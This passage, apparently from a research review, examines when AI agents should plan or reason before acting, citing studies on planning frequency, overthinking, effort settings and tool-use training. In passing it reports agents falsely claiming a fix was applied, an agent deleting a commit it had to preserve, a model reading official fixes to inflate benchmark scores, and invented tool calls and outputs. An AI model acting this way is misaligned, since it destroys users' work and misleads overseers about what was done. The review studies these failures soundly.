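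The evidence for planning first is good when a question's wording reveals the steps and the tools are stable and report their own failures. Looking up and comparing facts in a database is the clearest case. This evidence doesn't extend to searching an unfamiliar room, where even ReWOO's inventors expect a fixed plan to do badly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly advises developers to use ReAct in unknown environments and plan in advance for well-defined tasks with known tools. It also describes a hybrid in which the agent plans the main stages first and uses ReAct within each one. In the vase task, the agent could plan to "find a vase" and decide later in what order to search the shelves.

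## The view that agents should think before some actions and not others

An agent can also decide at each step whether to think. It might write a plan, take several actions without further reasoning, and think again when it finishes the plan or something unexpected happens. Advocates of this approach argue that reasoning before every action wastes effort on obvious steps and gives the agent too many chances to change its mind. They also object to fixed plans, because events can make a plan obsolete long before any action fails.

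*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2026) sets out this argument formally and tests it in two games. Other researchers, studying software agents, argue that models reason too much when they should be checking their ideas against the code.

### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues describe an agent with a context cₜ, which includes the latest observation and recent history, and a current plan pₜ₋₁. At each step, the agent decides whether to write a new plan (dₜ = 1) or keep the old one (dₜ = 0), then chooses an action based on that plan. One model does all of this in a single output, which begins with either a new plan or the action.

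The benefit of a new plan is the expected improvement in future reward:

A_plan(cₜ) = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)].

Here V(c, p) is the total reward the agent can expect from context c if it holds plan p, and E averages over the plans the model might write. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

C_plan, the total downside of writing a new plan, combines tokens, latency and noise. The token term is proportional to the length of the plan. Latency is the harm done by the delay, which is zero in a game that waits for the agent's turn but could be serious for a robot. Noise is the harm done by instability, when new plans keep changing what the agent is trying to do. The agent should write a new plan only when the benefit, A_plan, is greater than C_plan.

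Suppose an agent in a survival game is halfway through gathering wood, and making a new plan carries a penalty equivalent to 0.02 points of reward. The agent should carry on if nothing has changed, because a new plan might add 0.01 points, but it should stop and think if a monster appears, because a new plan might then add 0.3 points.

A plan usually becomes less useful as the agent acts and the world changes. Paglieri and colleagues call this plan drift. Plans go out of date sooner when they are more detailed or the environment is more volatile. How often an agent should replan therefore depends on the task and on the kind of plan the model writes.

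### Why frequent replanning makes an agent turn back

The instability cost is the least obvious part of the framework. Paglieri and colleagues write it as

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. Perfect plans (Q = 1) do no harm however often the agent writes them. Imperfect plans do more harm the more often the agent replaces them, because each new one may favour a different goal.

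A simple example shows how large the effect could be. An agent stands in a corridor with exits eight steps to its left and eight steps to its right. Either exit will do, so "go left" and "go right" are equally good plans, and the model picks one at random each time it plans. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needs to reach an exit.

| Steps between plans | Average steps to an exit | Average number of plans |
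|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |

The agent that replans at every step wanders back and forth, although none of its plans is bad by itself. Now suppose one exit is locked and there is a warning sign two steps down the corridor. An agent committed to eight steps would read the sign but still walk to the locked door. With both problems present, the best replanning interval is between one step and eight.

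Real models change plans less randomly than a coin flip would, since their context includes their recent actions and usually their last plan. Paglieri and colleagues did not measure k or Q either, and they offer the formula as a concept. An accurate estimate of V would already include any reward lost to instability, so the extra term mainly explains why a new plan may be worth less than it seems.

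### Planning every k steps

To test the idea, Paglieri and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to plan every k steps, for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to output only an action at other times. Another version never planned. Each version played 100 randomly generated instances of two games:

- **Graph search.** The agent moves between connected nodes to reach a target. It sees only the connections near its current position, so it regularly finds new routes and dead ends.
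- **Crafter.** In this simplified relative of Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fends off creatures. It has 17 possible actions and earns rewards for 22 achievements.

In both games, an intermediate frequency did best. Paglieri and colleagues call this the "Goldilocks" zone. In Crafter, the results for the main settings were:

| Llama-3.3-70B plans | Average reward | Output tokens |
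|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps earned 9% more reward than planning at every step and used 70% fewer tokens. Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and earned almost no extra reward. The token savings are clearer than the differences in reward, which are small.

In the graph search, Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, as the instability argument predicts, but the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. A plan can evidently keep an agent on course as well as divert it, so frequent backtracking alone doesn't show that an agent is planning too much.

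The best planning frequency also varied between models. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the graph search with no plans or a single plan at the start, possibly because the game was easy for it. In Crafter, Gemini had trouble with constant planning partly because it confused the plan marker with its own learned reasoning markers. Paglieri and colleagues describe the Goldilocks pattern as consistent across models and games, but these results support only the weaker claim that planning at every step is often not best.

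The every-step agent also may not represent ReAct well. It was prompted to write a new high-level plan for the whole task at each step, whereas many ReAct thoughts only record progress or interpret an observation. The software kept only the latest plan in the context, while a ReAct agent can reread all its earlier thoughts. The original ReAct agents from 2022 were also already selective in games, where they wrote thoughts only occasionally, although Paglieri and colleagues describe ReAct as a method that always plans.

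### Training a model to choose when to plan

Models asked to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan at every step or not at all, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages to decide when to plan.

They first had the 70-billion-parameter model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals of two to twelve steps in response to 16 different planning prompts. They then trained two versions of the small model to imitate these games, one on the plans and actions and the other on the same actions with the plans deleted. In the second stage, both versions played Crafter and improved through reinforcement learning. For comparison, the researchers also applied reinforcement learning to models that had skipped the first stage.

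| Training of the 8B model | Never plans: reward | Chooses when to plan: reward | Chooses when to plan: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both stages, the model that could plan earned 30% more reward than the one that could not. Without the imitation stage, in which the model saw examples of reasonable plans, planning made it worse and used over six times as many tokens.

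The trained 8B model also slightly outscored the 70B model's best setting (0.387 against 0.379) with 85% fewer tokens. This is useful in practice, but it isn't a fair comparison of planning methods, because only the 8B model had trained on the game.

The experiment's main gap is that it trained no model to plan at every step or at a fixed interval. The table therefore shows that a trained agent did better with some planning than with none, but not that choosing when to plan was better than planning on a schedule, the claim that separates this view from the others.

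Paglieri and colleagues also examined whether the model replanned at the right times. GPT-5 mini classified 41% of the trained agent's replanning as justified by events, compared with 35% after imitation alone. The agent finished 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%. In one game, it interrupted its task to find food when its health was low, as the framework recommends. But the modest percentages suggest that it still often dropped plans for no clear reason.

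Paglieri and colleagues had difficulty using the framework's penalty for planning tokens in training. Early on, penalizing frequent planning often led the agent to stop planning altogether, so they removed the penalty. In a later test, penalties on plan length made the agent plan less often and more briefly, with little effect on its score. They suggest that the model had absorbed much of the planning into its weights by then, which would mean that written plans helped more during training than after it.

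Better plans still helped the finished agent. When a person wrote the plans, it mined a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts, which it never did with its own plans.

### "Overthinking" in software agents

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how agents that fix software choose between thinking and acting. They tested 19 models from 2024 and early 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent working on a bug can reason about what a change would do, or make the change and run the tests. They define overthinking as relying too much on reasoning and failing to seek or use the results of trying the change.

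They identified three patterns, which they illustrate with an agent that has just received an error message about the indentation on line 10 of a file:

- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent considers rewriting the whole class and other possible repairs, while the same error keeps coming back.
- **Rogue actions.** The agent issues several edits at once without waiting to see what the first one does.
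- **Premature disengagement.** The agent announces that it has fixed the problem and ends the task without applying or checking the fix.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the overthinking in each trajectory from 0 to 10, without information on whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the trajectories by hand, and their scores agreed well with the model's. The paper gives the total as 4,018 trajectories in some places and 3,908 in another.

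Agents with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. Reasoning models had higher scores on average (3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models).

Cuadron and colleagues then ran OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort two or three times on each bug and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score.

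| o1 set-up | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Less overthought of two low-effort attempts | 27.3% | $800 |
| Least overthought of three low-effort attempts | 30.3% | $1,200 |

Two low-effort attempts came close to the high-effort result for 43% less money. These costs are simple multiples of $400, so they seem to leave out the cost of the scoring model.

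### Whether overthinking causes the failures

A difficult bug could cause both a high overthinking score and a failure, since an agent that can't fix the bug may reason at length because it is stuck. Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because weaker models find more bugs difficult. The smaller Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models had some of the highest overthinking scores, and they would probably have fixed few bugs however they divided their time between reasoning and acting.

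Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring rules. An agent that declares success without applying its fix gets a score of 10, and it will almost certainly fail. The scoring model could identify such a case without access to the outcome. An agent that repeatedly applies the same useless fix gets a score of 0, because it waits for a response each time. The score therefore measures neglect of feedback rather than how much the agent thinks, and the rules explicitly allow detailed planning that leads to action.

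The results for o1 confirm that overthinking is different from using more reasoning tokens. At high effort, o1 fixed more bugs on a single attempt than at low effort (29.1% against 21.0%) and had a lower average overthinking score (2.43 against 2.77). Cuadron and colleagues put the difference in scores at 35%, although their own averages imply about 14%. They conclude that extra reasoning tokens may reduce overthinking, which complicates citing the paper as evidence that agents should think less.

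The choice between two attempts is better evidence, because the same model made both attempts at the same bug. Picking the one with the lower score raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, so the score reflected more than the difficulty of the task. But the scoring model may simply have recognized the more competent attempt. Cuadron and colleagues did not compare this method with asking the scoring model which attempt looked more likely to be correct.

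A change in the software had a larger effect than a change in effort. When o1 at high effort could use function calling, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of what looked like poor judgement about when to act may therefore have been difficulty with the format. (Cuadron and colleagues caution that the same change had a much smaller effect on another benchmark, from 36% to 41%.)

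*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports a strong negative correlation (−0.70) between reasoning tokens and success across ten models. Yet raising the effort setting within a model significantly improved five of the ten, made no clear difference to four, and harmed one. Comparisons between models can therefore be misleading about whether a given model would do better by reasoning less.

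The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. It repeated its reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failures. This resembles what Cuadron and colleagues call analysis paralysis, so the problem does occur, but it affected one model in ten.

### Later comparisons of reasoning effort

Most current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason throughout a task. Comparing settings shows whether more thinking tends to help, but it is an imperfect test of selective thinking because the setting doesn't control which actions the model thinks about.

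The best-known negative result comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy.

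The paper's abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect and there were no ties, about 18 of the 36 comparisons would favour less reasoning, give or take three. The result is therefore evidence against a large, dependable benefit from reasoning, and weak evidence of harm. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, small by current standards. Kapoor and colleagues describe the effect as inconsistent across benchmarks.

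Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5. The models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort settings. But on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from "high" to "xhigh", it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

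Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so some reversals would occur by chance. In a smaller test with four attempts, Sun and colleagues found reversals at about the rate expected by chance, so they are weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

Individual trajectories show how extra effort can cause a failure. On a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort than at a lower setting, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved change) it had to preserve. The lower-effort attempt passed.

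The evidence on cost is stronger. On bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol fixed at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, so the agent took more steps and also thought more at each one.

Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it needed 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. This favours selective thinking over none, because a little reasoning replaced a lot of trial and error. The framework's token cost misses this saving because it counts the length of a plan but not the actions that the plan avoids.

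High effort can also raise an agent's score by making it more likely to look up the answer. In one benchmark of software bugs, the project's history contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Anyone comparing effort settings on the original benchmark would have attributed some of the looked-up answers to reasoning.

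Other recent results differ by task:

- **Finding the right tools.** In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's effort increased the share of five-task episodes it completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. Its token use hardly changed, because more reasoning meant fewer failed searches. With Claude Sonnet 5, low effort could even be the most expensive setting per solved task.
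- **Playing in real time.** *LOLPlay* (2026) tests agents in the video game *League of Legends*, which does not pause while they think. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low and medium effort and 6 at high effort. Neither of the other two models did better at high effort. This fits the idea of a latency cost, although the numbers are small and the experiment did not isolate delay as the cause.
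- **Building statistical models.** *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports 140 valid runs in which the effect of effort on quality depended on the measure of quality. Its effect on resource use was much clearer.

The gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that agents generally think too much. *League of Legends* and *ScrambleToolBench* differ as expected under the cost-benefit framework, since delay harms performance in the game and a failed search harms it in the tool test.

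### Escalating after a failure

Sun and colleagues also tested two ways of choosing the effort for each task. Letting a model read the task description and choose its own setting was not consistently better than choosing at random. They got better results with a simpler rule, under which the agent started at its lowest setting and tried again at its highest if a check showed that it had failed.

On Terminal-Bench, this rule raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 76.1% to 83.0% and Kimi K3's from 73.0% to 84.3%, also at lower cost. Four of the eight models succeeded more often but cost more.

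The comparison gives the escalating agent two advantages over one that always uses the highest setting: a second attempt and a reliable report of whether the first one worked. Two attempts at the highest setting might have done as well or better, though with more compute. Escalating also doesn't help where failure is hard to detect or impossible to undo, such as when a payment goes to the wrong person.

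Sun and colleagues included latency in their cost estimate by valuing the user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost. The escalating rule reduced the model's fees by 5% and the total cost, including waiting, by 20%. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is often untrue when an agent works in the background.

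### Models that set their own amount of thinking

The major developers now build some of this choice into their models. With Anthropic's adaptive setting, Claude decides on each request whether to think, so it can think after a surprising tool result and act immediately after a routine one. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *adaptive thinking*, the developer's effort setting changes how readily Claude thinks. At "low", Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At "medium" it may skip thinking for simple queries, at "high" (the default) it almost always thinks, and at "max" it always does.

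Developers can also influence the choice with ordinary instructions. Anthropic suggests that an agent's software could add a request to think hard at planning steps and a request to answer directly at routine confirmations. The developer then makes the decision dₜ in advance, choosing which steps should get a plan. Anthropic recommends measuring the results, because quality can drop on tasks that benefit from reasoning when Claude is asked to think less often.

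OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones within each effort setting. With GPT-6 and later models, a developer can also change the setting partway through a conversation without invalidating the cached context, for example by raising it for a difficult request and lowering it for a routine follow-up. With Claude, changing the effort setting invalidates the cache, so Anthropic advises developers to keep one setting and vary the instructions instead.

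Google took a similar approach with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes "dynamic thinking" as the default for Gemini 3 Pro. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a setting that lets developers limit the depth of thinking, and the model decides how much to think within that limit.

These descriptions explain what the models are designed to do but include no test of how well the models choose. Sun and colleagues' token figures suggest that the adjustment is incomplete. On tasks that a model could solve at its lowest setting, a higher setting still used far more tokens, and they describe effort as acting more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model uses only when needed. A model could use fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones, as OpenAI says, and still use too many on both.

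Some evidence links good performance with adjusting effort to a task's difficulty. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, compares how long six agents spent on easier and harder tasks. All six took longer on harder tasks, but the agents whose times rose least performed worst. The better agents may have succeeded because they recognized which tasks needed more work, or they may simply have been more capable and so able to make use of the extra time.

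## Whether training makes reasoning between tool calls useful

The agents in the sceptics' ALFWorld experiments wrote thoughts because the examples in their prompts contained thoughts. Current reasoning models write them because of training, which can make a larger share of them useful. A finding that prompted thoughts add little may therefore not apply to these models. But training could also teach a model to depend on its thoughts without improving their content, so even if a trained model performs worse without its thoughts, that doesn't prove they contain good plans.

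### How the training works

Yao and colleagues had already found that small models did better after fine-tuning on successful ReAct trajectories. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model also learns from its own failures. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an early example. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt it with small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. (This is not the group behind ReWOO.) A training attempt goes as follows:

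1. The model receives a question and an instruction to reason every time it gets new information.
2. It writes a thought, then either a search query or an answer.
3. If it wrote a query, the software searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the three most relevant passages to the context. The model then goes back to step 2.
4. When the model answers, a program gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
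5. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

The reward depends only on the answer, so nothing grades the thoughts or the queries directly.

Step 5 needs a rule for changing the weights. For a problem x and a trajectory of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give the standard one as the average over attempts of

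Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes token yₜ more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, determines how far to move them and, when negative, reverses the direction so that the token becomes less likely.

An agent's trajectory also contains tool results, which the model did not write. Including them in the update would train the model to predict them, and might encourage it to make them up. Developers can exclude them by multiplying each term by a mask, mₜ, that is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for tool results. In MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), tool results are part of the model's input at each step, and the update applies to what the model writes in response. The results still affect training, because the model reads them before it writes its next thought.

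A popular method called GRPO calculates the advantage by having the model attempt the same problem several times:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of four attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

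Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on a successful attempt reinforces any pointless thoughts in it along with the search that found the answer. Over many attempts these errors should cancel out, but only if pointless thoughts are no more common in successes than in failures.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on seven sets of factual questions, Search-R1 training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 40.3%, from 17.2% with ReAct prompting alone. A model trained to reason without searching averaged 27.6%. Learning to search therefore helped, but all three models reasoned in writing, so we can't tell from these results how much the written reasoning contributed.

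### Reasoning models that ignore their tools

A model that has learned to reason does not automatically reason between tool calls. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a tool for running Python code and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems. The "Thinking" models are reasoning models, unlike the "Instruct" model.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Accuracy with the tool (%) | Tool calls per attempt |
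|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The reasoning models scored 4 and 8 points lower when they had the tool, even though they almost never called it. Bad tool results can't explain the 30B model's 8-point loss, because that model received almost none. The change of prompt may have disrupted its reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are unusually sensitive to such changes, but the Instruct model lost even more (11.8 points).

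Even when Qwen3-30B-Thinking did use the tool, it could do so too late. In one attempt at a counting problem whose answer had to be a whole number, it reasoned in text until it reached 75.625, then ran code once to check. The code repeated the model's mistaken assumptions and rounded down, so the model answered 75. A retrained version found the correct answer, 88, by running code at intermediate steps and reasoning about each result.

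Older models without special training had the same difficulty. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that a code tool lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven benchmarks from 27.2% to 19.7%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with the tool, the model averaged 52.0%. Testing a model without such training can therefore give the wrong idea of how interleaving would affect a trained one.

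### Teaching a reasoning model to use its tool

Cheng and colleagues trained the two reasoning models in two stages. In the first, the models imitated trajectories from a stronger "teacher" model. Several choices affected how well this worked:

- **The teacher's style.** GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 were about equally accurate, but GPT-OSS ran many short pieces of code that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs. After imitating GPT-OSS, the 4B model made 29.3 calls per problem. After imitating MiniMax-M2.7, it made 1.2, was less accurate and wrote almost twice as much.
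- **The problems.** The researchers kept problems that the teacher solved much more often with the tool than without it. Compared with a random selection, this raised the 4B model's score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%.
- **Practice without the tool.** When the 4B model imitated only trajectories that used the tool, its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs that it could not run, made up their output, and often ran out of space. Adding text-only trajectories limited the fall to 49.0%.
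- **Length.** Leaving out teacher trajectories of more than 16,000 tokens raised the HMMT score from 78.3% to 82.5%.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the final answer and no bonus for using the tool. Cheng and colleagues instead chose problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the model would struggle to solve in text alone.

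Training was unstable at this stage. After one pass through the imitation data, the 30B model called the tool often but with little benefit, and reinforcement learning from that point eventually collapsed. Reinforcement learning also collapsed when it started after 16 passes, by which time the model had begun to copy incidental features of the teacher's work, such as its length. Starting after eight passes worked. Updating the weights four times on each batch of attempts also made training collapse, so the researchers collected new attempts after every update.

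The finished models did much better on five sets of competition problems:

| Model size | Original model, no tool (%) | Trained model, no tool (%) | Trained model, with tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 58.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 |
| 30B | 67.1 | 72.8 | 81.9 |

A quarter of the 4B model's gain and almost two-fifths of the 30B model's remained without the tool, so part of the improvement came from getting better at mathematics in general. The rest is good evidence that a model can learn to combine reasoning with code and benefit from it. But no version learned to run code without reasoning in words, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning between calls mattered.

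Han, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AIR*, used a similar method to train a model that answers questions about images. One filter kept only problems that the model solved more often with code than without it, by a set margin. They also adjusted the rewards based on the share of attempts that used code, to teach the model when running code was worthwhile. Unexpectedly, this also made long training runs more stable. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score by 6.1 points. As in Cheng and colleagues' work, the model needed practice on problems where the tool was worth using.

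### Keeping or discarding earlier thoughts

One way to test whether trained thoughts matter is to delete them after the agent acts. The agent still writes a new thought at each step, and it can see what it did earlier but not why.

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model trained to solve problems by writing Python. The training examples sometimes included broken code or a simulated tool failure, to teach the model to recover. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for each action according to its similarity to the action in a reference solution, but the content of its thoughts was not graded. The reward therefore did not depend only on a successful answer, whereas in Search-R1 it did.

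Retained reasoning raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks, which is more convincing than any single result. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The model attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, so this is a gain of ten correct attempts out of 240. The relative gains were 11.6% on the AMC 2023 competition, 11.2% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and 3.2% on MATH500.

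MiniMax (2025) published larger effects for its M2 model:

| Benchmark | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax ran these tests on its own product and published the results in a post urging customers to send M2's thoughts back to the model. It did not report the number of attempts or a margin of error. Its later technical report describes removing earlier thoughts before each call to the model, but gives no scores for the comparison. The report lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, although SWE-bench Verified had the smallest gain in the 2025 figures.

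Both sets of results have the same limitation. DeepTool and M2 were trained with their earlier thoughts in the context, so deleting those thoughts tested the models under conditions they weren't trained for. The results are a good reason for developers to pass earlier thoughts back to these models, but they don't show that a model trained without retained reasoning would perform worse.

MiniMax itself discards thoughts in some tests. When its search agents have used more than 30% of the maximum context, the software drops all the model's earlier replies and tool results. MiniMax-M2.7, a successor to M2, still scored 77.8% on BrowseComp under this rule. An agent can evidently do well on long searches without a complete record of its reasoning, although *The MiniMax-M2 Series* does not compare this setup with one that kept everything.

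### How much to think before each call

He and colleagues also varied the number of tokens DeepTool could spend on each thought. Accuracy rose with the budget and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. With a very small budget, the agent sometimes did worse than a version trained without long thoughts, especially on hard problems. They attribute this to shallow or cut-off reasoning.

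This result has the same limitation as the result from deleting old thoughts, because DeepTool was trained on long thoughts. It shows that interrupting such a model's thinking can work worse than using a model that never learned to think at length. A model trained to write short thoughts might use a small budget much better.

They measured the value of the extra thinking as

1,000 × (accuracy with thinking − accuracy without thinking) / tokens used with thinking.

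Suppose an agent solves 30% of problems without long thoughts, using 1,000 tokens each, and 40% with them, using 4,000 tokens each. The measure divides the 10-point gain by all 4,000 tokens, which gives 2.5 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. But the agent would have used 1,000 of those tokens anyway, and dividing by the extra 3,000 gives 3.3 points.

As the budget grew, this measure rose and then fell, while accuracy could still be improving, so the most efficient budget is not always the most accurate. A developer who mainly wants to avoid errors might reasonably allow more thinking than the most efficient budget provides.

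### Training with and without thoughts

Training two copies of a model, one with thoughts and one without, avoids the problem of removing something that the model has learned to rely on. Xu and colleagues did this with search agents, and He and colleagues with agents that write code. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, did it with agents that learned to call a variety of tools. The results disagree:

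| Study | Model | Training | Measure | Without required thoughts | With required thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | Factual questions, % correct | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning | Factual questions, % correct | 29.7 | 28.9 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation | Mathematics and science, % correct | 31.6 | 43.8 |
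| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Imitation | Mathematics and science, % correct | 32.6 | 46.4 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | Average reward on tool-use tasks | 0.28 | 0.45 |

(The figures for He and colleagues are simple averages of their seven benchmark scores.)

#### Search agents

Search-R1's instructions require the model to reason after every new piece of information. Xu and colleagues replaced this requirement with an instruction to search as needed and use the results directly. The 7B model improved on five of the seven question sets. Results were mixed on questions that need several facts, with its score rising by 6.6 points on HotpotQA and falling by 2.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

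Training was also more stable without the required thoughts. With them, the model eventually wrote more and more thoughts, many empty or repetitive, and then stopped searching or answering properly. In the ten training steps before this collapse, the number of thoughts correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Since every token in a successful attempt gets credit, the model could have learned to write more thoughts regardless of what they contained. Better training methods might prevent this, so the collapse is partly a problem with how the model learned to think.

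The experiment is a weak test of planning because the agents made so few searches. Even without the required thoughts, the 3B model learned to search exactly once for every question. The 7B model searched about twice, whether the question needed one fact or several. Xu and colleagues also could not fully reproduce Search-R1's published performance, so their version with thoughts may have been weaker than the original. Their results still show that a model can learn to search well without being told to reason at every step.

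Xu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Harder questions probably caused both, and the researchers acknowledge that other factors may have influenced the pattern.

#### Agents that write code

In He and colleagues' experiment, the version with long thoughts did much better, especially on competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model scored 38.3% with long thoughts and 15.0% without them. But the version "without thinking" still wrote a short analysis before its code, which counts as a thought under ReAct's definition, so the experiment compares long thoughts with short ones. The long-thought version also learned from examples of up to 15,000 tokens, compared with up to 7,000 for the other, so its training data may have contained more worked reasoning about mathematics.

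One problem shows what the longer thoughts could add. The task is to find the weight of a pizza, given that a third of it and 3½ cups of orange slices weigh the same as three-quarters of it and half a cup of slices, and that each cup weighs a quarter of a pound. The version with short analyses did not convert the last half cup into pounds. It then ran code to check its answer of 0.9 pounds against the same faulty equation, which could catch an error in the calculation but not in the equation itself. The version with long thoughts set up the equation correctly, fixed a spelling mistake in its code, and found the right answer of 1.8 pounds.

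#### Agents that call many tools

Yin and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. Their two versions had the same training data, reward and settings, and differed only in whether the model had to think before calling a tool. The average reward was 0.22 before training, and rose by 0.06 without thoughts and by 0.23 with them.

This is the best evidence in the three studies that trained thoughts are useful, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they add nothing. The search results may still be consistent with it, because choosing a query for a simple factual question may take less thought than solving a competition problem or combining several tools. The studies also used different training methods, which could explain the disagreement too.

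### Calls to tools that don't exist

Yin and colleagues present their experiment as a warning, because the version that learned more from thinking also became much worse at recognizing when it had no suitable tool, a failure they call tool hallucination. To measure it, they wrote requests that each required one of 296 specific tools and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to say it could not do the task. Another language model judged whether the agent had instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

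| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination with no tool (%) | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| After training without thoughts | 41.4 | 63.6 |
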